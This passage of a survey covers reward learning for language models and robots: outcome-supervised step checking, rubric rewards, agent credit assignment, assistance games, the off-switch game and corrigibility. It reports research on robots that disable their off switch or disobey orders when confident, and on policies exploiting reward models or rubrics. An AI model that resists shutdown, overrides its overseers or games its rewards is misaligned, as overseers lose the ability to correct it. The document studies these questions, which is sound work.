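In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) found a simpler method that works better, called TIPS. It asks a language model to check a solution in writing, mark each step right or wrong, and then decide whether the final answer is correct. The model gets a reward of 1 if that verdict is correct and 0 otherwise. Nobody checks its marks for the steps, but a model that spots the faulty step is more likely to get the verdict right, so training tends to reinforce careful checking.

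ProcessBench is a standard test of whether a method can identify the first wrong step in a solution, or recognize that there is none. Its score, F1, combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on correct ones. The table compares methods that start from the same small language model.

| Training | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|
| None | 63.8 |
| Step labels from continuations | 61.7 |
| 197,000 outcome labels, AutoPSV | 45.3 |
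| 197,000 outcome labels, ImplicitPRM | 41.5 |
| 3,200 outcome labels, TIPS | 77.7 |

TIPS needed about a sixtieth of the outcome labels that the two older methods used, and those methods did worse than the untrained model. With a version of the model that reasons at greater length, TIPS raised the score from 60.3 to 85.2. When the model gave only its marks and verdict, without written reasoning, training improved its score by 0.7 points instead of 13.9.

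Fan and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how much the written reasoning must reveal about the steps:

information about steps ≥ difficulty of the verdict − uncertainty from errors − what the steps leave open

Suppose the verdict is equally likely to be yes or no before the model starts reasoning (1 bit of uncertainty), the model gets 5% of verdicts wrong (0.29 bits), and the steps fully determine whether the answer is right (0 bits). The reasoning must then contain at least 0.71 bits about which steps are right. This guarantee is weak because the bound can never exceed one bit for a yes-or-no verdict, while finding the first error in a ten-step solution can take about 3.5 bits. The evidence that TIPS locates errors therefore comes from the tests.

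The last term explains why TIPS helps less on tasks where a model uses tools, such as search engines. The model can fail such a task by never making a necessary search, even if every step it took was reasonable. On a test of this kind, TIPS raised the share of first errors found from 43.7% to 49.1%. Training can also go wrong in mathematics, where one older model's verdicts kept improving while its marks for individual steps got worse, apparently because it had found a shortcut.

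### Step rewards with no labels

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) uses neither step labels nor correct answers. It puts a plus sign (correct) or minus sign (incorrect) after each step of a solution and measures the probability a language model gives each sign. If the probabilities of a plus after three steps are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6, the probability that the first error is in step 2 is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, compared with 0.10 for step 1, 0.11 for step 3 and 0.16 for no error. The method scores many solutions together, with earlier ones serving as examples for later ones, and trains a process reward model to find the most plausible errors.

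This was up to 15 percentage points more accurate at finding first errors than scoring each solution separately. When picking the best of eight answers to a problem, the model was right 60.1% of the time on average, compared with 60.0% to 60.8% for models trained with labels. One small model's average score was about 4 points higher when it was trained with rewards from this model than when it was trained by checking final answers. A version trained on human step labels was often unusable as a reward, because the policy quickly learned to exploit its errors.

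Removing the labels also removes any new information about what people want. The method works for mathematics because the language model already contains a good deal of information about which steps are valid. A robot couldn't use the method to learn whether its owner needs the grey cables.

### Rubrics for answers nobody can check automatically

Many tasks, such as writing a letter, have no single correct answer to check against. A rubric divides the judgement into yes-or-no criteria with weights, and a language model decides which ones an answer meets. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual formula:

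reward = (weights of good features present + weights of bad features absent) / (sum of all weights)

Bad features have negative weights, but the formula uses the absolute values, and avoiding a bad feature adds to the score. Suppose a rubric for a letter to a customer has +3 for giving the refund date, +2 for explaining the delay and −5 for inventing a policy. A letter that gives the date, doesn't explain the delay and doesn't invent a policy scores (3 + 5) / 10 = 0.8. A blank page doesn't invent a policy either, so it scores 5 / 10 = 0.5.

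Once a rubric exists, it can supply rewards for any number of attempts without further human work. It can also supplement automatic checks. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, one group found that combining rubric rewards for open-ended questions with answer checks for closed ones worked better than either alone. Other researchers use rubrics to penalise faulty reasoning that an answer check would accept.

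### Credit in long agent tasks

A language model that researches a question may make dozens of searches before it answers. The usual training method runs several attempts at the same question and compares their outcomes. If one of four attempts succeeds, every action in it scores +1.73 and every action in the other three scores −0.58. If a failed attempt contains nine useful searches and one mistake, the useful searches get the same −0.58 as the mistake that made the attempt fail.

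Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, score each search by how much closer it brings the correct answer. After every tool call, they measure how probable a frozen copy of the original model finds that answer, given everything the agent has read so far. They turn this into a gap d, which is larger when the answer is less probable. The credit for a call is

log( gap before / gap after )

If the first search reduces the gap from 4 to 2, its credit is 0.69. Repeating the search leaves the gap at 2, so its credit is 0. If a misleading page then widens the gap to 2.5, the credit is −0.22. The credits always add up to the logarithm of the ratio of the first gap to the last, here 0.47, so the agent can't increase its total credit by adding pointless searches.

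However, a search may only list pages, and the useful evidence appears when the agent opens one. TRACE therefore gives each call a share of the progress made over the next few calls. This weakens the guarantee against padding, but the final outcome still counts. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard research questions with a fixed collection of documents, training with TRACE raised a small model's score from 7.2 to 35.6 and a larger one's from 8.4 to 42.6. These gains include whatever ordinary training on outcomes would have achieved.

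TRACE needs the text of the correct answer. The method in *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) needs to know only which attempts succeeded. When an agent's history gets too long, the agent writes a summary and cites the earlier turns that mattered. By itself this would be easy to abuse, since the agent could cite everything. The method therefore compares citations across attempts at the same question, treating two searches as the same if they return mostly the same documents:

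- If at least two successful attempts cite a turn and no failed ones do, it gets extra credit.
- If successful and failed attempts both cite it, it gets no extra credit.
- If at least two failed attempts cite it and no successful ones do, it gets extra blame.

On BrowseComp-Plus, Self-Credit scored 8.5 points higher than the best competing training method with a small model and 5.6 points higher with a larger one. The test had only 83 questions, so these leads amount to about seven and five questions. Self-Credit also led by 4.9 and 4.7 points on two other research benchmarks.

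Credit for single steps is noisy, because the outcome also depends on everything the agent does afterwards. *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) weights a step's own credit by how much the choice of action affects the outcome. If that choice explains only a fifth of the variation in outcomes from a given state, the weight is 0.2. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets the balance by how improbable the response was under the model, on the theory that improbable responses mark real decisions. Both methods outperformed the alternatives in simulated household and shopping tasks, with almost no extra computing.

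### Which examples to show people

When labels are scarce, the choice of clips to show people during training matters. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different samples of the comparisons and asked people about the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. If the models give probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 that a person will prefer the first clip, the pair is worth showing. If all three give 0.5, they all predict that the clips are about equally good, and a person's answer would probably add little.

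Expected information gain makes this idea exact by measuring how much an answer should reduce the agent's uncertainty about the reward function, averaged over the possible answers. In the earlier example, the robot gave even odds to "tidy" and "careful", which predicted that the user would prefer the clip with the phone on the shelf with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.9, respectively. Asking about that pair of clips has an expected gain of 0.40 bits, out of the 1 bit needed to determine which candidate is right. Asking about a pair for which both candidates predict 0.5 has an expected gain of zero, even though the answer is as unpredictable as possible.

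Unlike the value of information, information gain also counts facts that can't affect any decision, such as the rewards in the long-Y's corridor. But calculating the value of information means working out how the agent would behave after every possible answer, which is impractical for large tasks.

Disagreement is an easy substitute to compute, but it hasn't proved very reliable. On some of Christiano and colleagues' tasks, it did worse than choosing pairs at random. Ibarz and colleagues found that in Atari it was no better than random choice and slowed down training, so they chose clips at random. As with the cautious watering robot, disagreement can't reveal a mistake that all the models share.

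### Asking about behaviour that never happened

An agent that asks only about its own behaviour can't learn about situations it hasn't been in. A robot trained in an office without phones would never ask about throwing one away. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, have the agent make up examples instead. Their method is called ReQueST:

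1. The agent explores at random, and a model learns which situations occur and how actions change them.
2. The program uses this model to invent sequences of behaviour.
3. The user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and several reward models train on the labels.
4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 until the reward models stop changing, and only then does the agent start work.

The program looks for four kinds of behaviour. Some sequences make the reward models disagree. Others have very high predicted rewards, which exposes behaviour that the models wrongly consider excellent. A third group has very low predicted rewards, which adds examples of danger, and the fourth consists of sequences unlike anything the user has seen. In each case, the program maximises

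score for the chosen aim + λ × log( probability of the sequence )

A high λ keeps the examples realistic, and a low λ allows stranger ones.

One test used a square map with a goal near one corner and a trap near the opposite corner. The agent trained in the goal's corner but later started from the trap's corner. Agents trained only on judgements of their own behaviour never learned about the trap, and 75% of their later runs failed. ReQueST collected judgements of invented positions all over the map. Its reward model correctly classified every unsafe position, and the agent never entered the trap.

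Reddy and colleagues intended the map to favour ReQueST, and it did, though a λ of zero was essential there. In a car-racing game, where training and testing conditions were the same, the most realistic examples worked best. Choosing examples for the four aims also worked better than drawing them at random from the model of the environment. It led to much better driving in the racing game and mainly reduced the number of labels needed on the map.

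The users in these experiments were simulated. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022) used ReQueST with real people in a three-dimensional simulation, and the agent learned with about a tenth of the unsafe behaviour that reinforcement learning typically involves. Some danger remains in the first step, learning a model of the environment. If the agent explores at random, it may break real things. Using recordings of people doing their usual work would avoid this, but the recordings may contain few examples of mistakes.

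### Choosing the type of feedback

An agent can also choose how to ask for feedback. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) studies robots that know their main task but not which side effects people mind, such as breaking a vase. The robot can ask a person to approve an action, say how bad it is, pick the safer of two actions, demonstrate a safe one, or watch and step in when necessary. Each type of feedback takes a certain amount of effort, and the person provides it with a certain probability.

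The robot first groups similar situations and asks more questions about the groups where earlier answers contradicted its predictions. It then picks a type of feedback by weighing how informative each type has been, how likely the person is to respond, and how much effort a response takes. Types it has rarely used get a bonus, so it doesn't settle on one too early.

In four simulated tasks, this caused about as much harm as the best alternative, or less, for the same budget. Corrections taught the robot quickly but required constant supervision. Approvals took less effort per answer, but the robot needed many more of them. Demonstrations worked better before corrections when the robot was pushing a box and after them when it was avoiding vases, so a designer would have had difficulty choosing the best order in advance. The simulated people were immediate and accurate whenever they answered,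 and the robot knew beforehand how much effort each type of feedback would take.

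## Acting and asking while the objective is uncertain

In the methods described so far, people supply evidence and the agent uses it. When a person and a robot work in the same room, the robot also has to decide when to act, when to ask and when to let the person stop it, before it knows what the person wants. The person can help by acting in ways that make their wishes clear.

### The assistance game

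Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, model this situation as a game with two players. Researchers now often call it an assistance game. It is a Markov decision process with these changes:

- The person and the robot each choose an action at every step, and the next state depends on both.
- The reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) depends on the state, the two actions and a parameter θ, which stands for what the person wants.
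- Only the person sees θ. The robot starts with a prior over its possible values.
- Both players receive the same reward, and each sees what the other does.

The robot always tries to maximise the person's reward, and it gets better at this as it learns about θ. A robot that sees someone making coffee every morning should therefore learn to bring that person coffee, without starting to want coffee for itself.

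Planning for two players with private information is usually very hard, because each has to consider everything the other might have seen. In an assistance game, the only private information is θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to turn the game into a problem for one imaginary coordinator that sees everything except θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the person a rule that lists an action for every possible θ. The coordinator then updates its posterior using what the person's action reveals about θ.

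This is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which a single decision-maker can't see the whole state. It has only |S| × |Θ| hidden states, one for each pair of a world state and a value of θ. It also follows that the robot can act optimally by tracking only the current state and its posterior over θ.

The problem is still hard because, with ten possible actions and 20 possible values of θ, the coordinator has 10²⁰ rules to choose from at each step. The two players would also have to agree on their strategies in advance. Most practical methods instead fix a model of how the person behaves, which makes the person part of the robot's environment and leaves only the robot's policy to find.

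### Teaching is different from acting well

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people act as if the robot weren't there. In an assistance game, people can often do better by giving up a little reward to teach the robot something.

In the paper's example, a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ can be anything from 0 to 1. The person first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

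Suppose θ is 0.49, so staples are slightly better. Two staples are worth 1.02, while one of each is worth 1.00. Someone who ignored the robot would make two staples. The robot would conclude that θ was below 0.5, estimate it at 0.25 and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.02 on their own work and gains 4.1 on the robot's. The best strategy is to make one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

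Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compared the two kinds of demonstration on simulated maps, using 500 sets of reward parameters. In one example, the expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map. The teacher also visited a second good area. Robots that learned from the teacher did better on every measure, even though all the robots used ordinary maximum-entropy inference. The teacher was a program that knew how the robot learned, so the experiment shows how much teaching can help but doesn't measure how well people teach.

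Doing nothing can even be the best signal. In a cooking task from *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the person sometimes waits instead of picking an ingredient. Waiting would waste time for someone cooking alone, but picking any ingredient would be more likely than waiting to confuse the robot about the recipe.

### The off-switch game

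A robot with a fixed goal has a reason to stop people switching it off, because it can't achieve the goal while it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a very small assistance game to work out when a robot would leave its off switch alone.

The robot is considering an action worth U to the person. The person knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act without asking, which earns U, or switch itself off, which earns 0. It can also propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

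Suppose a robot could clear a desk that probably holds only rubbish, and the utility U of clearing it is +2 with probability 0.8 and −3 with probability 0.2.

- If it acts at once, it expects 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 1.0.
- If it waits for someone who never makes mistakes, it expects 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6.

The robot should wait. The extra 0.6 comes from the bad cases, in which the person presses the switch and avoids a loss of 3. That 0.6 is the value of the information in the person's decision, as with the owner's answer about the grey cables.

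Now suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

0.8 × (1 − e) × 2 − 0.2 × e × 3 = 1.6 − 2.2e

This is more than 1.0 only if e is below 0.6 / 2.2, or about 0.27. If the person makes mistakes more often than that, the robot does better by acting at once.

The robot waits only because the person's decision depends on U. If lightning were the only thing that could switch it off, waiting would be worth 1.0 times the probability of no lightning, and the robot would disconnect the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car knows fairly well what it should do, and the toddler's decisions are poor evidence of whether it is doing that, so the car shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

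A single error rate is a simplification, since people tend to make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Under the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, the person wrongly stops the good action 12% of the time and wrongly allows the bad one 5% of the time, so waiting is worth 1.38. If the person is less reliable, with β = 0.25, these error rates rise to 38% and 32%. Waiting is then worth only 0.80, so the robot acts instead.

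If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the benefit of waiting over the best alternative is

σ² × sensitivity − |μ| × P(the person overrules the robot)

Sensitivity is how much the probability of permission rises, on average, when U rises by one unit. The person overrules the robot by stopping an action the robot expected to be good or allowing one it expected to be bad. Greater uncertainty about U increases the first term.

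A designer can't simply make the robot as uncertain as possible, however, because it would then have trouble telling good actions from bad ones. In simulations, the average reward was highest when the robot was exactly as uncertain as the evidence justified. Extra uncertainty lowered the reward more when the robot had more actions to choose from.

### What happens when the robot becomes confident

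As the robot learns, its uncertainty shrinks, and so does its reason to wait. The table uses the same payoffs of +2 and −3.

| Probability that the action is good | Acting at once | Waiting for a faultless person | Waiting pays if the person's error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 27% |
| 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 14% |
| 0.99 | 1.95 | 1.98 | 1.5% |
| 0.999 | 1.995 | 1.998 | 0.15% |

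A robot that is 99% sure an action is good would ignore someone who makes a mistake one time in fifty. If its confidence is justified, people lose little, because the robot goes ahead only when the action is almost certainly good. But a robot that is confident and wrong does the same calculation, so nobody can stop it.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) argues that some disobedience is worthwhile. In its model, a person gives an order at every step, and the robot decides whether to follow it. The best robot estimates the reward function from all the orders so far and acts on the mean of its posterior. When the person sometimes gives poor orders, this robot gets more reward than one that always obeys. It also becomes less obedient over time, until it follows only the orders that are best.

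The argument assumes that the robot's model is right. Milli and colleagues tested what happens when the robot has the wrong list of features. With irrelevant extra features, it obeyed more often than it needed to but still did better than a blindly obedient robot. With features missing, it obeyed too little, and sometimes people would have been better off if it had always followed orders. They therefore recommend giving the robot too many features rather than too few.

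They also suggest a way for the robot to notice that a feature is missing. Suppose it thinks only the length of a route matters, and its owner orders the middle one of three routes. The owner would have ordered the shortest if shorter were better, or the longest if longer were better, so something else must matter, such as whether the route crosses a carpet. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks how many its features could explain. If they can't explain enough, it keeps obeying. This improved results when features were missing and did no harm when they weren't. However, the robot can't detect a missing feature that made no difference to those ten orders.

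*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) studies a robot that estimates people's preferences from what they communicate. If people aren't fully rational, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about their preferences. A robot that relies on a machine-learning model that outputs a single best guess, with no measure of uncertainty, could therefore disable the switch.

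The original game also gives the robot no other way to learn U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if it had one, it might disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself. In the example, suppose the robot could learn U on its own, but doing so reduced its payoff by 0.1. It would then expect 1.5, compared with 1.38 from waiting for someone who errs 10% of the time.

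### When nothing a person does can correct the robot

Even a robot that watches people closely can fail to be "corrigible", or open to correction. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows this with building blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. The person adds one more, then the robot adds the last. A wide shape needs both new blocks at the side, while a tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

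Suppose the person wants the wide shape but the robot gives it a probability of only 20%. The person puts a block at the side. Someone who wanted the wide shape would always do this, and someone who wanted the tall shape would do it half the time. The robot's probability therefore rises to

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 33%

The robot still assigns a higher probability to the tall shape, so it puts the last block on top. If the person had put their block on top, the robot would have been certain that they wanted the tall shape and would also have completed it. The robot completes the tall shape in both cases whenever its initial probability for the wide shape is below one third, no matter how rational it assumes the person to be.

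The solution is for the robot to assume that the person is trying to be understood. It reasons in four steps:

1. It imagines a person who builds as if alone.
2. It imagines a robot that interprets people in this way and sometimes makes mistakes.
3. It imagines a second person who knows how that robot would respond and chooses a block accordingly.
4. It treats the real person's block as the choice of this second person.

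Someone who wanted the tall shape would now put their block on top, because that is just as good for building it and removes all doubt about which shape they want. A block at the side therefore means the person wants the wide shape. If the person follows this reasoning perfectly, the robot's probability for the wide shape rises to 100% from any starting value above zero.

The signal is weaker if people follow the reasoning only loosely. With β = 1 for both the person and the imagined robot, a block at the side raises the probability from 20% to only 31%, so the robot still builds the wrong shape. With β = 5 for the person, the probability rises to 71%.

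Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this reasoning gives the best possible joint strategy in games where every goal has its own signal and signalling doesn't reduce the reward. They also give an efficient way to check whether a game meets these conditions. The paperclip game doesn't, because it has only three signals for infinitely many values of θ, and signalling sometimes reduces the reward.

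The method also makes some misunderstandings worse. Suppose someone who wants the tall shape puts a block at the side without thinking about the robot. A robot using ordinary inference from the 20% prior would have built the tall shape, but the new robot builds the wide one. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that their robot responds more to what people do, so people have more control over the result. So far, only proofs and the block example support this tradeoff, and the method has not been tested on people.

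### A test with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ goals

Earlier experiments with assistance games used fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) used more than 10⁴⁰⁰. A person builds a house in a simplified version of Minecraft, and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions with ten types of block, which allows more than 20,000 actions. The reward is +1 for each correct change to a block and −1 for each incorrect one.

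Laidlaw and colleagues first trained the assistant with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Most of the assistant's early attempts at building were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own blocks helped slightly, but meant that it could benefit from preventing the person from building.

Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates guessing the goal from choosing an action. It is based on AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. It works as follows:

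1. A neural network looks at everything that has happened so far. It predicts which type of block belongs at each position and what the person will do next.
2. A search simulates different sequences of actions, using these predictions to estimate the rewards and the person's responses.
3. The assistant takes an action that the search favours.
4. After several games, the network trains on the true goals, the person's actual actions, the rewards and the results of the search.

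With a simulated builder, the best version of PPO built 7% of the house, and AssistanceZero built 27%. Working alone, the builder completed 71% of the house in 200 actions. With AssistanceZero's help, it completed 80% in 158 actions. AssistanceZero did equally well when it skipped the search after training, so its advantage didn't come from extra computation during the game.

The simulated builder has to behave like a real person, or the assistant will learn to help with behaviour that real people don't show. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions. After five minutes, people had finished 42% of a house on average. Programs trained to maximise reward had finished at least 96%, while programs trained to copy the recordings had finished at most 18%. A program that combined copying with planning had finished 44%, so they used it to train the final assistant.

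They then compared this assistant with two trained by the usual steps for language models. One learned from 10,000 simulated sessions to predict what a builder would do next, and acted only when it was confident, much like a code-completion tool. The other received further training to imitate an expert human assistant.

| Assistant | House completed | Builder's actions | Share built by assistant |
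|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the builder | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also imitates an expert | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Real people rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several liked how it learned from corrections. For example, if it had built a wall too high and the person removed a block or two, it removed the other extra blocks.

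This is good evidence that large assistance games are solvable, but weaker evidence that they work better than ordinary training. The imitating assistant learned from only nine sessions with the expert. Laidlaw and colleagues also didn't compare AssistanceZero with an assistant trained on human preferences throughout, partly because it is hard to judge single actions, such as whether a step to the left is better than a step up. Movements like these usually make up more than half of an assistant's actions.

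AssistanceZero also hides the reward only while the assistant is acting. During training, a program has the plan of every house and scores every block. To use the method for other tasks, designers would need a large set of realistic goals and a way to score each one. For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest using written task descriptions as the goals, with one model playing the user and another judging the result. In programming, the goal could be a set of tests, some hidden from the user. The assistant would then have a reason to fix bugs that the user would never notice.

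### Goals that emerge in conversation

In Minecraft the plan is fixed before the game starts, but in conversation people often work out what they want as they go. Someone might ask for cake ingredients, then decide on a vanilla cake for 12, and mention only when asked that it can't contain dairy. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu et al., 2025) extends the assistance game to cover this by replacing the fixed θ with a set of goals, written in ordinary language, that can grow, shrink and change.

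Their method, GOOD, uses a language model to maintain a list of possible sets of goals:

1. After each exchange, the model revises the list and adds new possibilities, including goals that the person has only implied.
2. It removes those that have become unlikely or irrelevant.
3. It compares the remaining sets in pairs and decides which of the two better fits the conversation.
4. The agent acts on the sets that win often enough, and can ask about the others.

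Each clear win adds two points for the winner and two against the loser. A set with 8 points for and 2 against has an estimated success rate of 0.8, and so does one with 80 for and 20 against, but the second estimate is much more certain. The agent relies on a set only if its estimated rate is high and the uncertainty is low.

Ma and colleagues tested the comparisons separately on 30 multiple-choice questions. When the correct answer was among the candidates, pairwise comparison picked it every time, while asking a model directly for the most likely answer or for probabilities worked 56% to 63% of the time. When the model had to come up with the candidates itself, pairwise comparison was right only 33% of the time, about the same as the other methods, so the difficult part was thinking of the right goal.

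In tests on grocery shopping, household tasks and programming, at least one version of GOOD matched or beat agents that worked from the conversation or a summary of it, at a slightly higher cost per exchange. Language models simulated the users and did most of the judging. GOOD also scored much higher for interpretability, partly because the test penalised any agent that didn't list its goals.

### When a clarifying question is worth asking

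An assistant with several possible goals in mind can ask the user which one is right. Many systems keep asking until they are sure enough. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, instead weigh how much an answer would improve the result against the trouble of asking. Their method, REVOIR, needs no extra training of the language model:

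1. The model lists a few things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation.
2. It writes several possible questions and simulates the user's answers to each.
3. For each simulated answer, it updates its scores and estimates how good its response would then be.
4. It subtracts a cost for reading the question and writing the answer. If the best question is still worth more than responding now, it asks that question.

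Suppose a request has two possible meanings, with probabilities of 70% and 30%. A response is worth 1 if it addresses the right meaning and 0 otherwise, and asking a question first subtracts 0.1. Responding now has an expected value of 0.7 and asking first has an expected value of 0.9, so the assistant should ask.

But suppose the user can correct a wrong response, which also lowers the reward by 0.1. Responding now is worth 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.97. The assistant should respond without asking, because seven times out of ten the user won't have to say anything more. If a wrong response did real damage, such as deleting a file, asking first could be better again.

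Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on 2,000 ambiguous questions. Methods that asked questions to reduce uncertainty gave nearly as accurate answers as REVOIR, but with GPT-5.4-mini they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. In a comparison using a smaller model, REVOIR was the only method that needed fewer questions and corrections in total when users could correct it. Models given ordinary prompts asked very few questions and gave clearly worse answers. Giving a model more time to reason didn't reliably help, and generally made it ask fewer questions.

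In a second test, a simulated household robot cooked for users with hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56.0% of new users' preferences when its prompt included examples of other users. A model trained to ask good questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. Without the examples, REVOIR did about as well as a robot that always asked, with one-eleventh as many questions.

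REVOIR considers only one question at a time, so it can miss cases where two answers would be useful only together. A bandit agent can similarly wrongly reject every observation because it evaluates each one alone. Language models also simulated the users. When people checked 89 of the simulated decisions to accept or reject an answer, they agreed with 72.

### Learning to work together

People and assistants can also develop their own signals over time. A user might learn that a one-word request gets a short answer, while the assistant learns when short answers work. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies how quickly a person and an assistant can learn such signals. In each of T rounds, the person sees their current preference and acts. The assistant sees the action but not the preference, and responds. Both then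 see the reward. The preferences can change from round to round, but not in reaction to what the person or the assistant does.

The benchmark for total reward is the best fixed pair of policies, one for how the person acts on each preference and one for how the assistant responds to each action. With ten preferences and five actions each for the person and the assistant, there are about 30 billion such pairs, and checking them all quickly becomes infeasible as these numbers grow.

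The algorithm avoids this by treating the assistant's policy as a list that pairs each human action with a response. For any preference, the person uses whichever entry gives the best result. Each new entry tends to add less than the one before, because the existing entries already cover many preferences. Efficient methods exist for problems with such diminishing returns.

The person's algorithm uses such a method to choose a good phrasebook and rarely changes it. The assistant learns a response to each human action separately and adapts when the phrasebook changes. Over T rounds, together they earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best pair would have earned, minus a shortfall that grows as T^(3/4). If they agree in advance on a code for announcing phrasebook changes, the shortfall grows only as T^(1/2). Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, the shortfall is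 about 32,000 without the code and 1,000 with it.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 63% unless RP = NP, a widely doubted conjecture in complexity theory. Their guarantee requires the person to follow the prescribed algorithm, which real users are unlikely to do. It also requires the assistant to see the reward after every round, so it doesn't apply when the supervisor leaves the room.

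## What the evidence leaves undecided, and errors in the model of the human

All the methods so far infer the reward from what people do, choose or say. Even with unlimited evidence, several reward functions may fit equally well. The learner may also be wrong about how people's behaviour depends on what they want, in which case more evidence can make it more confident in the wrong answer.

### Reward functions that fit the same evidence

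A constant reward, such as zero, makes every policy optimal, so it fits anything a perfectly rational person might do. It doesn't fit the behavior of most Boltzmann-rational people, because they would choose uniformly at random if every option were equally good.

Some alternatives fit both kinds of people. One way to construct them is potential shaping. Pick any function Φ that gives each state a number, called its potential, and change the reward of every step as follows:

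R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The reward here can depend on the next state, s′, as well as on s and a. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) to the return. The second step, after discounting, adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), so the two γΦ(s₁) terms cancel. In the long run only −Φ(s₀) remains, which the agent's actions can't change. This shaping therefore doesn't change which policies are optimal.

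Suppose binning a wrapper is worth 2 and ends the task, γ is 0.9, and Φ is 2 while the robot holds the wrapper and 0 otherwise.

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Picks up the wrapper | 0 | 1.8 |
| Bins it | 2 | 0 |
| Drops it on the floor | 0 | −2 |

In both columns, the return is 1.8 for picking up the wrapper and binning it, and 0 for picking it up and dropping it. The shaped reward comes earlier, as in the (2, 0) split of a clip's total, but it includes a penalty for dropping the wrapper, so the robot can't gain by picking up the same wrapper repeatedly.

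Reward can also move between the possible results of a single action. The robot spills one in ten of the half-full cups it grabs. If holding a cup is worth +1 and spilling it is worth −4, grabbing one is worth 0.5 on average. Grabbing is also worth 0.5 on average if holding is worth 0 and spilling is worth +5. A reward function that penalises spills can therefore lead to the same behaviour as one that rewards them.

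Researchers call this problem partial identifiability. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) defines it as several rewards being equally plausible given the feedback. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out what various kinds of evidence would leave undecided even in unlimited amounts.

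| Evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| All the optimal actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| A Boltzmann-rational person's choices in every state | Shaping, and moving reward between the results of an action |
| Exact total scores for whole episodes | Shaping with a potential of 0 in every starting state, and the rewards of steps the agent can never reach |
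| Noisy comparisons of whole episodes | Shaping with equal potentials in all starting states, and the rewards of steps the agent can never reach |
| Noisy comparisons of clips of any length | Only the rewards of impossible steps |
| Error-free comparisons of clips of any length | The scale of the rewards, and in some tasks everything except their order and which are above or below zero |

"Noisy" means that people make mistakes exactly as the Boltzmann formula predicts, with a known β. Clips of any length include single steps and empty clips. Comparing a single step with an empty clip shows whether the step's reward is above zero, which comparisons between clips of equal length can't show.

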